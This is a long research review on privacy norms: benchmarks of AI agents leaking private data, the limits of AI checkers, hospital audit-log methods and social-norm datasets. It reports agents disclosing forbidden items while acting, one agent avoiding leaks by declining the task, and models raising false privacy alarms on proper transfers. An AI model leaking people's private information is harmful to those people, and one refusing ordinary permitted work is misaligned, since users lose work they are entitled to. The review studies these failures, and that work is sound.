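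Eleven models judged every case from a short description, from a story and from a record of an assistant's work. They then completed the task in that record themselves. The table shows how often four of the models got the improper cases wrong. The first three columns are calculated from the precision and recall that Wang and Zhang report.

| Model | Approved from a description | Approved from a story | Approved from the work record | Shared the photo when acting |
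|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 6% | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0% | 2% | 15% | 92% |

Both models could tell proper transfers from improper ones much better than their actions suggest, so strictness doesn't explain the difference between their judgments and their actions. When GPT-4o judged the work records, it approved 87% of the proper transfers and 10% of the improper ones, a gap of 77 percentage points. When it acted, it shared the photo in 98% of the proper cases and 90% of the improper ones, a gap of 8 points. For GPT-5, the gaps were about 80 and 35 points.

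These models are now old, but newer ones also leak. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduced AgentCIBench, a test of agents that operate a user's apps. Each of its 117 scenarios fills a workspace with messages, appointments, shopping lists and other items, and gives the agent an everyday request. The researchers specify which items the agent's message must include and which it must leave out. Of the 15 agents tested, 12 leaked at least one forbidden item in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%.

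| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked something | Declined or gave no real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 46% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0% |

Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar leak rates, but Opus usually completed the task and left out the private items, while GPT-5.4 often avoided leaking by not doing the task.

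The rates are weak evidence of how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych built the scenarios with a search program that kept those in which other agents had leaked. Opus 4.7 also did noticeably worse on a different set of difficult cases in *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), where it leaked in 34% of cases, or 23% when its instructions emphasized privacy. GPT-5.5, the best model in that test, leaked in 23% and 15%, respectively.

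Some of the forbidden items are also debatable. In one run, a user asked Opus to check a to-do list and send Nora "a quick message with the remaining" tasks. Opus sent all 12, and the entries about a vet, a plumber and a dry cleaner counted as leaks. The user probably meant only the work tasks, but a human assistant could easily have read the request as Opus did.

### What the question gives away

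The results on matched cases support the view that checking is easier than doing, since the same models were much better at judging whether information should be shared than at sharing it appropriately themselves. But the tasks also differed in how much the model had to work out. Whoever asks "May John tell Emily about Michael's crisis?" has already identified the recipient, her relationship to Michael and the information at stake. An assistant writing to Emily must notice for itself that the crisis is private and that she is the wrong person to tell.

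If an assistant's main difficulty is noticing that a norm applies, prompting it to check should help. Goel and Gurevych told three agents to name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing anything. Among the tasks the agents attempted, the share with a leak fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The agents also included everything required in 86.3% of scenarios, up from 63.2%.

Wang and Zhang had a similar result when they told models to check a transfer against privacy norms before making it. Mistral Large 3 then shared the photo in 30% of improper cases instead of 82%, and still shared it in 92% of proper ones. When they instead told Mistral only to reason explicitly before sharing an image, it shared the photo in 9% of improper cases, but in only 13% of proper ones.

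In both experiments the agents had the same information about the case as before. They could apply the norm well enough once they considered it, so much of judges' advantage over actors seems to come from being asked about the norm. An actor can get most of that advantage by asking itself the same question before it acts. This is useful for people who build assistants, but it is weaker support for relying on a separate checker.

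A separate checker can do badly if nobody tells it what the message is for. Goel and Gurevych had another model remove private details from the agents' drafts without telling it the task. The share of scenarios with a leak fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share in which the message included everything required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The checker removed 1.3 to 2.0 items per message, often the ones the recipient needed.

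By contrast, the scoring system for the same test had the lists of required and forbidden items. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators (0.89 after correcting for chance). When the researchers replaced the scorer's model judge with one from another company, 99.8% of the verdicts on leaks stayed the same. The comparison isn't exact, because the filter had to edit the drafts and the scorer only had to find items in them. Still, finding a listed item in a message is much easier than deciding which items belong on the list, and the researchers had already made those decisions for the scorer.

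Even the five elements can be hard to extract from a story. Hussain and colleagues wrote 97 stories about information that concerns several people, such as a group photo or a shared calendar, and asked eight open models from 2024 to identify the people and the information involved. Seven of the eight identified the other people affected less than 74% of the time, and a checker that misses someone can't assess whether that person would object.

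### Work that takes several steps

An assistant often collects its information over days. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, point out that PrivacyLens supplies the full context in advance and scores only one final action. Their test, PrivacyBench, has 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails and appointments arriving between tasks. Each private fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it, and the assistant has to work out who is on it.

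Six models avoided leaks in 68% to 90% of single tasks, but in only 13% to 53% of whole sequences. The second range is close to what one would expect if the risk of a leak were independent for each task. An assistant with a 90% chance of avoiding a leak in each of six tasks has about a 53% chance of finishing all six without one. At 68% per task, the chance is about 10%.

Here, a simple instruction about privacy changed the success rate on single tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points. A more elaborate procedure, in which the assistant traced where each fact came from and what the recipient could infer from it, raised the success rate on whole sequences by 22 to 55 points. So the large gains that Goel and Gurevych got from a short prompt may not carry over to longer work.

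A pilot study of 39 sequences also illustrates how a checker can miss leaks if it checks only whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant leaked private information in 87 of 240 tasks, and in 67 of those it had done what the user asked. In one sequence, it scheduled a meeting to dismiss an employee and revealed a covert investigation to that employee, a leak that checking the calendar for the meeting would not have detected.

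Staab and colleagues also describe leaks in which the message never states the private fact. Suppose an assistant tells a colleague that its user is unavailable every Thursday afternoon. This reveals nothing to most people, but a colleague who knows that a nearby clinic sees cancer patients only on Thursday afternoons might guess the reason. A checker that read the whole message and every document the assistant used could still miss the leak if it didn't know what the colleague already knew.

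### When facts are missing or false

In all of these tests, someone decided in advance which transfers were proper. Real requests often lack the facts needed to decide whether a transfer is proper. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that people judge privacy using information outside the text of a conversation, so no observer, human or computer, can make the same judgments without it.

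*Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) describes an insurance agent who asks an assistant to send a client's insurance information to a coworker on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The dataset labels the transfer "inappropriate", but Gemini 2.5 Pro called it appropriate, reasoning that coworkers normally share such details and that the company presumably had security rules. Gemini is right if the coworker also handles that client's account; otherwise the label is right. The description omits this detail, so the error reflects a guess about the facts more than a misunderstanding of privacy.

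To study how common such guesses are, Yi and colleagues created a proper counterpart for each of the 493 improper cases in PrivacyLens. They asked three models whether it was "okay" to share the information, with and without a reminder to consider privacy norms. They use "recall" for the share of proper transfers that a model approves. The table converts their results into the share of violations that each model flagged and the share of proper transfers that it wrongly flagged.

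| Model | Violations flagged | False alarms | Violations flagged, with reminder | False alarms, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 31% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 24% | 96% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 37% | 98% | 56% |

The models caught most violations but also raised many false alarms. The reminder made them flag more cases, and false alarms increased more than caught violations did. On a benchmark like PrivacyLens, which contains only violations, the reminder would have looked like a clear improvement.

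When Yi and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times with some randomness, their answers varied more on proper cases than on improper ones. The researchers also disagreed more about the proper cases. Both results make sense if a transfer is proper only when several conditions hold and the description mentions just a few of them, whereas one bad fact can be enough to make it improper.

Yi and colleagues then built a system called Camber, which fills in missing context. A model judges a case and gives its reasons, and the system uses those reasons to find the points on which the model had to make assumptions. It then adds a plausible fact on each point and has the model judge the case again. In the insurance case, those points would be whether the coworker was authorized to see the file and whether Slack was an approved channel.

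For comparison, the researchers also added irrelevant details. In one case, an alumni office employee tells a new acquaintance when somebody graduated. An irrelevant detail is that the graduate had recently won recognition for environmental work, while a relevant one is that the graduate's record is marked "do not disclose".

Filling in context based on the models' reasons increased precision by up to 13.3%, meaning that a larger share of the transfers the models approved were proper. It also increased recall, as Yi and colleagues define it, by up to 22.3%, meaning that the models raised fewer false alarms. Their verdicts also depended less on how the question was worded.

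These gains show how much a checker improves when it gets the missing facts, though a note that reads "do not disclose" comes close to stating the verdict. They don't show that a checker could get the facts, since Camber invents them instead of asking anyone. A real assistant would have to ask its user, who may be busy, or search the company's records, which may not contain the answer. Still, the method seems a good way to find out which question to ask.

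A checker may also have to deal with false statements. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play both sides of a conversation in which one person wants private information from the other. In some scenarios nothing called for the information, and in others it was really needed but the wrong person asked for it. For example, a college's billing office needs a student's bank details to pay a refund, but a fellow student asks for them.

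When Gemini 2.5 Flash played the person who held the information, it always shared it with the billing office when the office asked, and never with someone who had neither a relevant job nor any need for it in that situation. Mistakes were more common when the need was real but the asker was the wrong person. The summary "gave her bank details, which were needed for a refund" would be true in both the proper and improper versions of the refund case, so a checker would also need to know who received the details.

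In another of these conversations, a man posing as an immigration officer asks a woman for her Social Security number. She asks for an official way to verify who he is. He replies that he can't give her access to one without the number and warns that delay could threaten her immigration status, so she gives it to him. The transfer is improper because he is not an officer. It is harder to judge whether she acted reasonably on what she knew, because she did ask for verification but could also have called the immigration service directly. A model judge that reads a description calling the man a "scammer" doesn't have to work out whether he is an officer, which was the hard part of her decision.

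### Stating the norm

A checker may have all the facts and still fail to identify the relevant norm. CI-Bench, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, uses 44,000 artificial dialogues and emails from eight areas of life to test separately whether a model can understand the context, identify the relevant norm and judge whether a transfer of information is appropriate. Hussain and colleagues report that models tested on it could understand the context of a conversation but had trouble when the conversation covered several topics or moved from one setting to another. For example, when colleagues discussing a project start talking about somebody's divorce, a different norm may apply.

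The specificity of a stated norm seems to matter. The general reminder in Yi and colleagues' experiment mostly made models stricter. Goel and Gurevych had more success with a list of four points, which included whether the recipient needed each item and whether it was appropriate for that person. Across three agents, the list cut the share of attempted tasks with a leak from 51.7% to 15.8%, and the messages became more complete. But they tested agents that write messages, so their experiment can't show that the list would help a checker.

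Tamber and colleagues collected comments from people who marked any leaks in two sample responses to each case and explained their reasons. Four model judges then assessed new responses to the same cases, with and without the comments. Agreement between the judges on what counted as a leak, corrected for chance, rose from 0.47 without the comments to 0.71 with them.

Judges can agree with each other more and still be wrong, so the researchers also compared the judges' answers with careful labels that the researchers had made for 60 responses. Agreement with those labels averaged 0.45 when the judges saw no comments and 0.54 when they saw comments on the other response to the same case. This improvement is smaller than the increase in agreement among the judges, and 60 responses is a small sample. A comment such as "he shouldn't have mentioned her medication" also both states a norm and identifies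 the sentence that breaks it, so it is unclear how much the judges gained from learning the norm alone.

### How far people agree on the answer

One difficulty is that people disagree about the right answer. For PrivacyAlign, 599 people read cases and marked whether an assistant's response leaked private information. Two people who judged the same response agreed 78.4% of the time, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.56. The corrected figure was only 0.12 for whether a response had left out something it should have included, partly because omissions were rare. The annotators also hadn't seen the emails and notes that the assistant had read, so they could usually identify an omission only if the other response included the missing information.

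Disagreement puts a limit on any checker's score. Suppose that a fraction q of people would call a response a leak. Two people chosen at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The best a checker can do is give the majority's answer, which matches one randomly chosen person with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If A is the average agreement between two people over all cases, a checker that doesn't know whose verdict it has to match can be right at most this often:

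(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With A at 78.4%, the limit is about 88%, so a model judge that scores 85% against individual verdicts may have little room to improve, even though it appears to get one case in seven wrong. Researchers can raise the limit by comparing the checker with the majority verdict instead, but then the score no longer reflects how many people would object to the checker's verdicts.

People agree even less about what they personally find acceptable. Guo and colleagues took 60 improper transfers from PrivacyLens and wrote nine versions of each message, varying how much detail it gave and how easily a reader could identify the person it was about. They asked 169 people to imagine being the sender, the recipient or that person, and to say whether they would be comfortable with each version.

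Participants were comfortable with about half of the messages. Their approval ranged from 74% for vague, anonymous versions to 29% for detailed ones that identified the person. A checker that receives only "John told Emily about Michael's family" can't determine which version John sent, though participants' answers depended heavily on the version.

Two people in the same role agreed on 59% of the messages on average, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. By the formula above, a checker that knows nothing about the individual can then be right at most about 71% of the time. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 62% of people's answers from the case alone, and 72% when it also saw their answers to six earlier cases. So knowing a person's past choices brought the model roughly to the limit for a checker without that knowledge, and any large further improvement would require knowing more about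 the person.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement about privacy norms. Guo and colleagues asked people what made them comfortable, but someone may dislike a transfer and still accept that it is proper, as a patient might when a doctor reports an infectious disease. The researchers also told participants to focus on the level of detail and how identifiable the person was, which may have drawn their attention away from the recipient.

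Even so, 29% were comfortable with the most detailed and identifiable messages, though PrivacyLens treats all of these transfers as violations. An assistant that works for one person can learn which messages that person finds acceptable, but a checker that applies one standard to everybody will sometimes flag a message that both the sender and the person it concerns would accept.

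## Auditing who opened a patient's record

Hospitals typically let far more employees open a patient's record than have a reason to. Strict permissions could lock a doctor out of a record in an emergency, and they would soon be out of date, since medical students and junior doctors change departments as often as once a week. Many hospitals therefore keep a log of who opened which record and check it for misuse afterwards.

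*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) studies one such log from the University of Michigan Health System. Each entry gives the time, the employee, the patient and a code for what the employee did, such as viewing lab reports. One week of the log contains about 4.5 million entries, covering 12,000 employees and 124,000 patients.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, lets employees use a record without the patient's authorization only for certain purposes, such as treatment and billing. Whether an access is a violation therefore depends on why the employee opened the record, which the access log doesn't show. A nurse who opens a neighbor's record to prepare an infusion leaves the same kind of log entry as one who opens it out of curiosity. Hospitals often investigate only after a complaint, or when the patient is famous.

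### What it means to act for a purpose

Tschantz and colleagues say an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor who sees only behavior can never be sure of the motive, but can work out what someone planning to treat the patient would have done and compare that with the log.

This account handles some cases that simpler ones get wrong. A doctor who orders a test for treatment acts for that purpose even if the test fails. If a doctor could reach a diagnosis by either consulting a specialist or ordering an MRI scan, either action would be for diagnosis, even though neither is necessary. Tschantz and colleagues require only that the action not be redundant, meaning that the purpose would have been served less well if the person had skipped it and done everything else the same.

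They model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices with uncertain results. The model lists the possible situations, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward for how well the action serves the purpose. The best plan maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rᵢ is the reward at step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a later version of the work, Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, surveyed how people use the word "purpose". The planning account matched the answers much better than an older account, on which an action is for a purpose if it furthers that purpose.

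### Two purposes and one log

The main example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyzes X-rays. The doctor takes a patient's X-ray, which is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the doctor has to send it to the practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points, and a second opinion adds nothing.

Suppose γ is 0.9. If the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12 points, while sending the X-ray away first is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it away is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 points, and doing nothing is worth zero. A doctor who cares only about profit earns 9 points for sending away any X-ray and nothing otherwise.

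| X-ray | Best plan for treatment | Best plan for profit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose immediately | Send to the practice |
| Unclear | Send to the practice | Send to the practice |

Suppose the rule allows referrals only for treatment. If the log shows that the doctor sent a clear X-ray to the practice, the auditor has found a violation, because a doctor planning for treatment wouldn't have sent it. If the X-ray was unclear, the log fits both purposes, so the auditor can't tell which one the doctor had.

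The general argument treats the log as a function of the behavior, which may leave out some of what happened. Let L be the set of all behaviors that would have produced the log, and let T be the set of behaviors that fit a best plan for treatment. The auditor can conclude that the doctor broke the rule if

L ∩ T = ∅

meaning that no behavior belongs to both sets. If the sets overlap, the doctor may have been planning for treatment. Even if every behavior in L is also in T, the doctor may have had another purpose that leads to the same actions. Tschantz and colleagues think that such purposes exist in almost any realistic case, so they consider proving compliance "practically impossible".

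They add that this matters little, since a doctor whose behavior always fits treatment is at least doing the right things. That is fairly convincing for the X-ray, because the patient gets a useful test whatever the doctor's motive, but less so for opening a record. A nurse assigned to her ex-husband's ward for the day may open his record, learn something, and use it against him months later. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz and colleagues extended their account from actions to the use of information, but a log of who opened which record doesn't show how anyone used the information.

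The asymmetry reverses if the rule forbids referrals for profit instead of allowing only those for treatment. An auditor can then prove compliance if the log doesn't fit a plan for profit, as when the doctor diagnoses a clear X-ray without sending it, but can't prove a violation if the log does fit one. Tschantz and colleagues advise auditors to investigate only if the log fits the forbidden purpose and no permitted one, as when the doctor sends a clear X-ray.

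They also state that exactly the same plan can be best for treatment and for profit. Their own numbers don't support this, because a doctor interested only in profit would send the clear X-rays too. An auditor could therefore learn more from a hundred patients than from one. A doctor who sent all ten unclear X-rays and none of the 90 clear ones probably wasn't thinking only of profit. But a doctor who expected an audit might send only the unclear ones to avoid suspicion.

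### Assumptions behind a proven violation

Even a proven violation can be a mistake if the auditor's model is wrong. For example, if a second opinion would improve the diagnosis of a clear X-ray but the model leaves this out, sending the X-ray may be the best plan for treatment and still be flagged. The method also assumes that people choose the best plan available, so an honest doctor who makes a poor choice will look like a violator. Tschantz and colleagues see some benefit in this, because the investigation would show the doctor where to improve.

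People often have several purposes at once, which also makes it hard to tell what an action was for. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a man in Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He would drive if he were attending only one, but he can attend both only by flying. One could test whether a flight was for the lecture by asking whether he would have taken it without the lecture. By that test, even the flight to New York was partly for the lecture, so the conference should pay for it, which seems wrong. The researchers leave this problem unsolved.

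They also suggest ways to avoid questions about motive. Some regions keep a shared store of medical records, and a doctor may want to read the record of someone who isn't currently a patient. Suppose reading it would improve the person's care by 10 points, but there is only a 2% chance they will ever see this doctor, so the expected benefit is 0.2 points. If the doctor could instead use the time to read medical literature and improve the next patient's care by one point, opening the record isn't the best plan for treatment.

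Few doctors would do this calculation, but the organization that runs the store could do it for typical cases and turn the results into a simple rule. For example, doctors might be allowed to read such records only when a future visit is very likely. A hospital could also forbid doctors to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. An auditor can check compliance with rules like these much more easily, but the rules will prevent some referrals that would have helped patients.

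### Checking what the log settles

A log may also lack facts that have nothing to do with motive. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, developed a way to check as much of a policy as an incomplete log allows. Their program marks each basic statement in the policy as true, false or unknown. A statement can be unknown for several reasons:

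- It requires human judgment. HIPAA lets a hospital send a patient's information to the police if it believes the patient's death was suspicious, and a program can't look up a belief.
- It concerns the future, such as whether the hospital will answer a request on time.
- The relevant fact is in another computer system.
- The log has gaps, so the auditor can't be sure what happened earlier.

The program evaluates the parts of the policy that can be decided from the log and returns the parts that can't. Auditors can run it again on those parts when they have more information.

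One of the paper's sample policies lets a hospital send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. With D for "the recipient is the patient's doctor", T for "the purpose is treatment" and C for "the patient consented", the condition is

(D and T) or C

| What the log settles | What remains to be decided |
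|---|---|
| D is true, C is false | T |
| D is false, C is false | Nothing; this is a violation |
| D is false, C is unknown | C |
| C is true | Nothing; this complies |

In the first row, a person has to decide whether the stated purpose counts as treatment. In the last row, an auditor can sometimes prove compliance, because a log can record consent. The difficulty that Tschantz and colleagues describe arises when the rule depends on a motive.

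In an example from Garg and colleagues, a patient named Alice asks for her medical record on day 3, and Bob from the records department sends her a message on day 11. The policy requires the department to reply as soon as is feasible and within 30 days. The program can confirm that Bob had the right role and met the deadline, but people must decide whether the message contained her medical record and whether the hospital could have replied sooner.

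The researchers proved that the program always finishes, and that the remainder contains only statements the log doesn't settle. They also proved that the remainder will give the same verdict as the full policy, whatever information arrives later. These guarantees assume the log's entries are correct. For instance, the program relies on labels that the sender attaches to each message, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels may not match the contents.

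HIPAA has 84 clauses about sending health information. Garg and colleagues estimated that their program could settle every basic statement in 17 of them, and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. These figures probably overstate how much work the program would save, because the remaining statements are the difficult ones. Deciding whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious may take longer than all the automatic checks together.

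### Finding the reason in other data

A hospital often has the missing facts elsewhere in its database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her record. Fabbri and LeFevre define an explanation as a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the employee. An appointment with Dr. Mike explains Dr. Dave's access only if the database also records that the two doctors work together.

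They tested this idea on the Michigan log, using records of appointments, visits and documents such as doctors' notes. They later added records of lab tests, medication orders and scans such as X-rays, because many of the unexplained entries came from departments that serve the whole hospital, such as pharmacy.

| Entries | Evidence used | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Employee's own appointments, visits and documents; earlier access | 90% |
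| All, last day | The same, plus inferred teams | Over 94% |
| First access to a patient | Employee's own appointments, visits and documents | 11% |
| First access to a patient, last day | All data, plus inferred teams | About 73% |

The figures for first accesses are a better test than the 94% figure. In the 94% figure, an entry counts as explained if the same employee had opened the same record before, and such repeat entries make up most of the log. This rule makes sense for a doctor who follows a patient over several days, but it also counts an employee's second visit as explained when there was no good reason for the first.

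Only 11% of first accesses had a direct explanation, largely because appointments name the doctor but not the nurses who work with the doctor. The database didn't record who worked together, so Fabbri and LeFevre inferred teams from the log itself by linking employees who opened the same records. If n people opened a record, that record added 1/n² to the strength of the link between each pair of them. A record that three people opened added 1/9, while a celebrity's record that 100 people opened would add only 1/10,000, so employees who opened it out of curiosity would barely look like a team.

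A program then grouped employees with strong links. One group clearly consisted of staff from the cancer center. Another contained psychiatric staff and the medical students who were training with them that week. Official department codes would not have shown this connection, because the students had their own code.

Larger teams explain more entries, but some of the explanations are false. To measure this, the researchers created a fake log the same size as the real one by pairing employees and patients at random. With data on appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the entries explained by the broadest useful teams were real. When the researchers added lab, medication and imaging data, the figure fell to 66%.

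Random pairs are probably easier to detect than real snooping, because people tend to snoop on people they know. If a nurse opened the record of a colleague being treated on her own ward out of curiosity, the database would still contain a good explanation for the access. The fake log can't show how often this happens.

### What an unexplained access shows

If 6% of the week's entries remained unexplained, the Michigan auditors would have about 270,000 to review. Most of these were probably proper. The departments with the most unexplained entries included anesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. The data didn't show why each of these nurses had treated a patient, so the system couldn't connect the nurse to the patient. The researchers also lacked data on appointments outside the weeks around the study.

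The reason for opening a record is sometimes documented late. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Fabbri points out that a doctor may see a patient and not write a note until 24 hours later. An auditor who checks before the note is written will find no reason for the doctor to have opened the record.

Even so, removing the explained entries can make violations much easier to find. Suppose that 450 of the 4.5 million entries were improper, or one in 10,000, and that the system explained none of them. Then 450 of the 270,000 unexplained entries would be improper, or one in 600. An auditor who picked from the unexplained entries would find violations about 17 times as fast as one who picked from all entries at random, but in 599 of every 600 reviews, the employee would have done nothing wrong.

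These results also limit how often an auditor can prove a violation. Tschantz and colleagues argue that the auditor has to rule out every permitted purpose. A missing appointment doesn't rule out treatment if the hospital doesn't record everyone who treats a patient. An appointment doesn't prove compliance either, because the doctor may have opened the record for another reason. Without further facts, the auditor can usually only decide which employees to ask. As with the forwarded address, complying is easier than checking, since employees usually know whether they are treating the patient.

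### Later attempts to automate the audit

Fabbri and LeFevre (2012), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, added patients' diagnoses to the evidence. A diagnosis of cancer, for instance, could help explain why a cancer specialist opened the record. Fabbri also founded Maize Analytics to sell this kind of auditing. According to a presentation at a 2017 workshop, Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses*, the product filtered out 95% to 99% of accesses. That is the company's own figure, and at Michigan's volume it would still leave between 45,000 and 225,000 entries a week.

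Many hospitals instead use rules that flag particular kinds of access as risky, such as opening the record of a relative or coworker. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2018) examined such rules using 8 million accesses from one week. Five simple reasons could explain 16% to 43% of the flagged accesses. Hospital employees sometimes treat their coworkers, so a flag alone is weak evidence of a violation. But an employee with a clinical reason to open a record may also have a personal one.

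Other systems learn what is normal for an employee or a role and flag departures from it. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) describes a system from 2014 that compared employees' behavior with that of similar users. That system relied on data from a single site and ignored the time of day and the organization each employee worked for. Unusual behavior is often proper, so systems of this kind may flag a nurse who covers another ward for one night. They may also miss a nurse who snoops on patients in her own ward, because her behavior can look routine. A review of health data security, *Patient-Generated Health Data (PGHD)*, calls for more work on separating anomalies from malicious acts.

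There is little evidence on how well newer systems work in practice. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, published in 2026, notes that researchers rarely test these methods on real audit logs. Calculating recall from a real log also requires someone to determine which accesses were improper.

### Asking the people involved

A hospital can ask employees for their reason before they open a record. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes a "break-the-glass" procedure in which users must enter a specific reason before opening a restricted record, and security or compliance staff monitor each access. This captures the reason while the employee still remembers it. However, the employee under review writes the explanation, so a dishonest one can falsely enter "treatment". Fabbri and LeFevre also warn that asking for a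 reason every time would heavily burden staff.

A hospital's wording matters when it questions employees about opening a record. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports a 2018 trial at a large medical center. The monitoring system flagged 444 employees who were not on the patient's care team and had no permission to open the record. About half received an email the night they were flagged, stating that they had opened a record "without a known work-related purpose" and that unauthorized access violates privacy. The word "known" is important because a hospital that has no reason on file can't yet accuse anyone of snooping. This hospital had a stronger case because it could also check whether the employee had permission.

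Patients can help too if the hospital lets them see who opened their records, because they know things that the hospital's database doesn't contain, for example that a clerk who opened their record is a former partner. But they often don't recognize the names of staff who had a good reason to open it, such as the radiologist who read their X-ray. In an interview study, *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System*, one patient described seeing that a health worker other than their dietitian had opened their old reports. The patient couldn't tell why and felt uncomfortable.

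## Manners and roles across settings and countries

Roles affect everyday manners as well as access to medical records. People expect a customer to drink coffee in a café, but the barista shouldn't drink it while serving. Ziems and colleagues built NormBank, a collection of about 155,000 norms, to record differences like these. The earlier example about a waiter drinking soda comes from NormBank.

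### One behavior under changing facts

Ziems and colleagues gave crowd workers in the United States a setting and a behavior, such as spitting in a dentist's office, and asked when the behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. Researchers often do the reverse, describing a situation and asking people how to behave in it. In the study, "expected" means that the behavior is a duty or very likely, and "unexpected" means that it is forbidden, taboo or very unlikely. The workers answered by combining facts about the place, the people's roles, their personal attributes (such as age or religion) and what else they were doing. For instance, spitting is unexpected from the dentist, and from a patient who is still checking in.

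Dancing can have all three labels. It is okay in many casual settings, expected of a professional dancer, and unexpected of an adult visiting a dying relative in the hospital. Further facts can reverse the label again, as in the table, where each row adds a fact to the row above. The first two rows follow an example from Ziems and colleagues, and the last two are invented.

| What the checker knows | Verdict |
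|---|---|
| A woman is dancing | Okay |
| She is in a hospital, visiting her dying father | Unexpected |
| Her father has asked to see her dance once more | Okay |
| The patient in the next bed is trying to sleep | Unexpected |

A checker who stopped after any of the first three rows would reach a verdict that the next row overturns.

This makes it hard to write a fixed list of the facts a checker needs. A fact can also be harmless by itself and matter only in combination, as with the waiter who is working. NormBank's norms use 2.6 facts on average, and its menus offer 928 roles, 578 personal attributes and 404 features of the environment. For each behavior, there are about 1.8 million ways to pick two of these and 1.2 billion ways to pick three. Most combinations are impossible or make no difference, but someone has to consider them to find out which.

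The workers could choose facts from the menus or type their own, and they typed their own 31% of the time. For facts about what else the person was doing, they did so 59% of the time. The researchers paid a bonus for each extra fact, which may have encouraged workers to add some that weren't needed. The researchers' general categories covered 94% of the facts. A form for checkers could therefore include most of the right questions, such as what the person's role was and what else they were doing, even though nobody could list all the possible answers.

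NormBank is less reliable as a source of verdicts. When other people reviewed a sample, they judged only 55% of the situations to be correctly labeled. Some of the disagreement came from unfamiliar customs. One worker marked honoring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, probably because they knew the tradition, while another marked it as unexpected. The label "unexpected" also doesn't always mean that a behavior is wrong. One entry applies it to growing tomatoes in a garden in freezing weather without a greenhouse, which is foolish but doesn't break a social norm.

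### Judging with and without the scene

In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's verdicts improve when it is given a description of the scene. They paired actions with photographs and asked five people whether each action was okay, wrong or impossible there. On the 934 cases where all five agreed, GPT-4 matched their answer 43.2% of the time when given only the action; random guessing would score 33.3%. When it was also given another model's description of the photograph, it scored 74.7%.

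The researchers looked for actions that are fine in one scene and wrong in another, so the gain would probably be smaller for ordinary actions. Annotators disagreed on more than half of the roughly 2,200 cases, although they all saw the same photographs. For example, they disagreed about whether reading a book at a concert was rude.

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on video instead, with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about clips filmed by people wearing cameras. In one clip, somebody is stuck in mud, and the question is what the camera wearer should do next. The best answer is to move to dry ground and let the person use the wearer's body as an anchor, which is safer than stepping into the mud and more cooperative than keeping a distance. The model also has to choose the best justification, and it scores only if both answers are right.

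People averaged 92.4% on this test, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9%. On 200 questions whose answers five people had confirmed, the best score was 64.7%. Rezaei and colleagues also gave some models the questions alone, or with a text description of the clip that Gemini 1.5 Flash had written.

| Model | Question alone | With a text description | With the video |
|---|---|---|---|
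| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | Not reported |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the researchers removed questions that models could answer without the video, so the column can't show how often a scene matters in daily life. For comparison, always picking the same option would have scored 25.3%.

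The other two columns are more informative. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.7% with the video but only 14.7% with its own description of the video. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that language cannot fully capture things like facial expressions and distances between people. That is probably true, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 41.5% with the same descriptions, so they must have contained much useful information that the other models failed to use.

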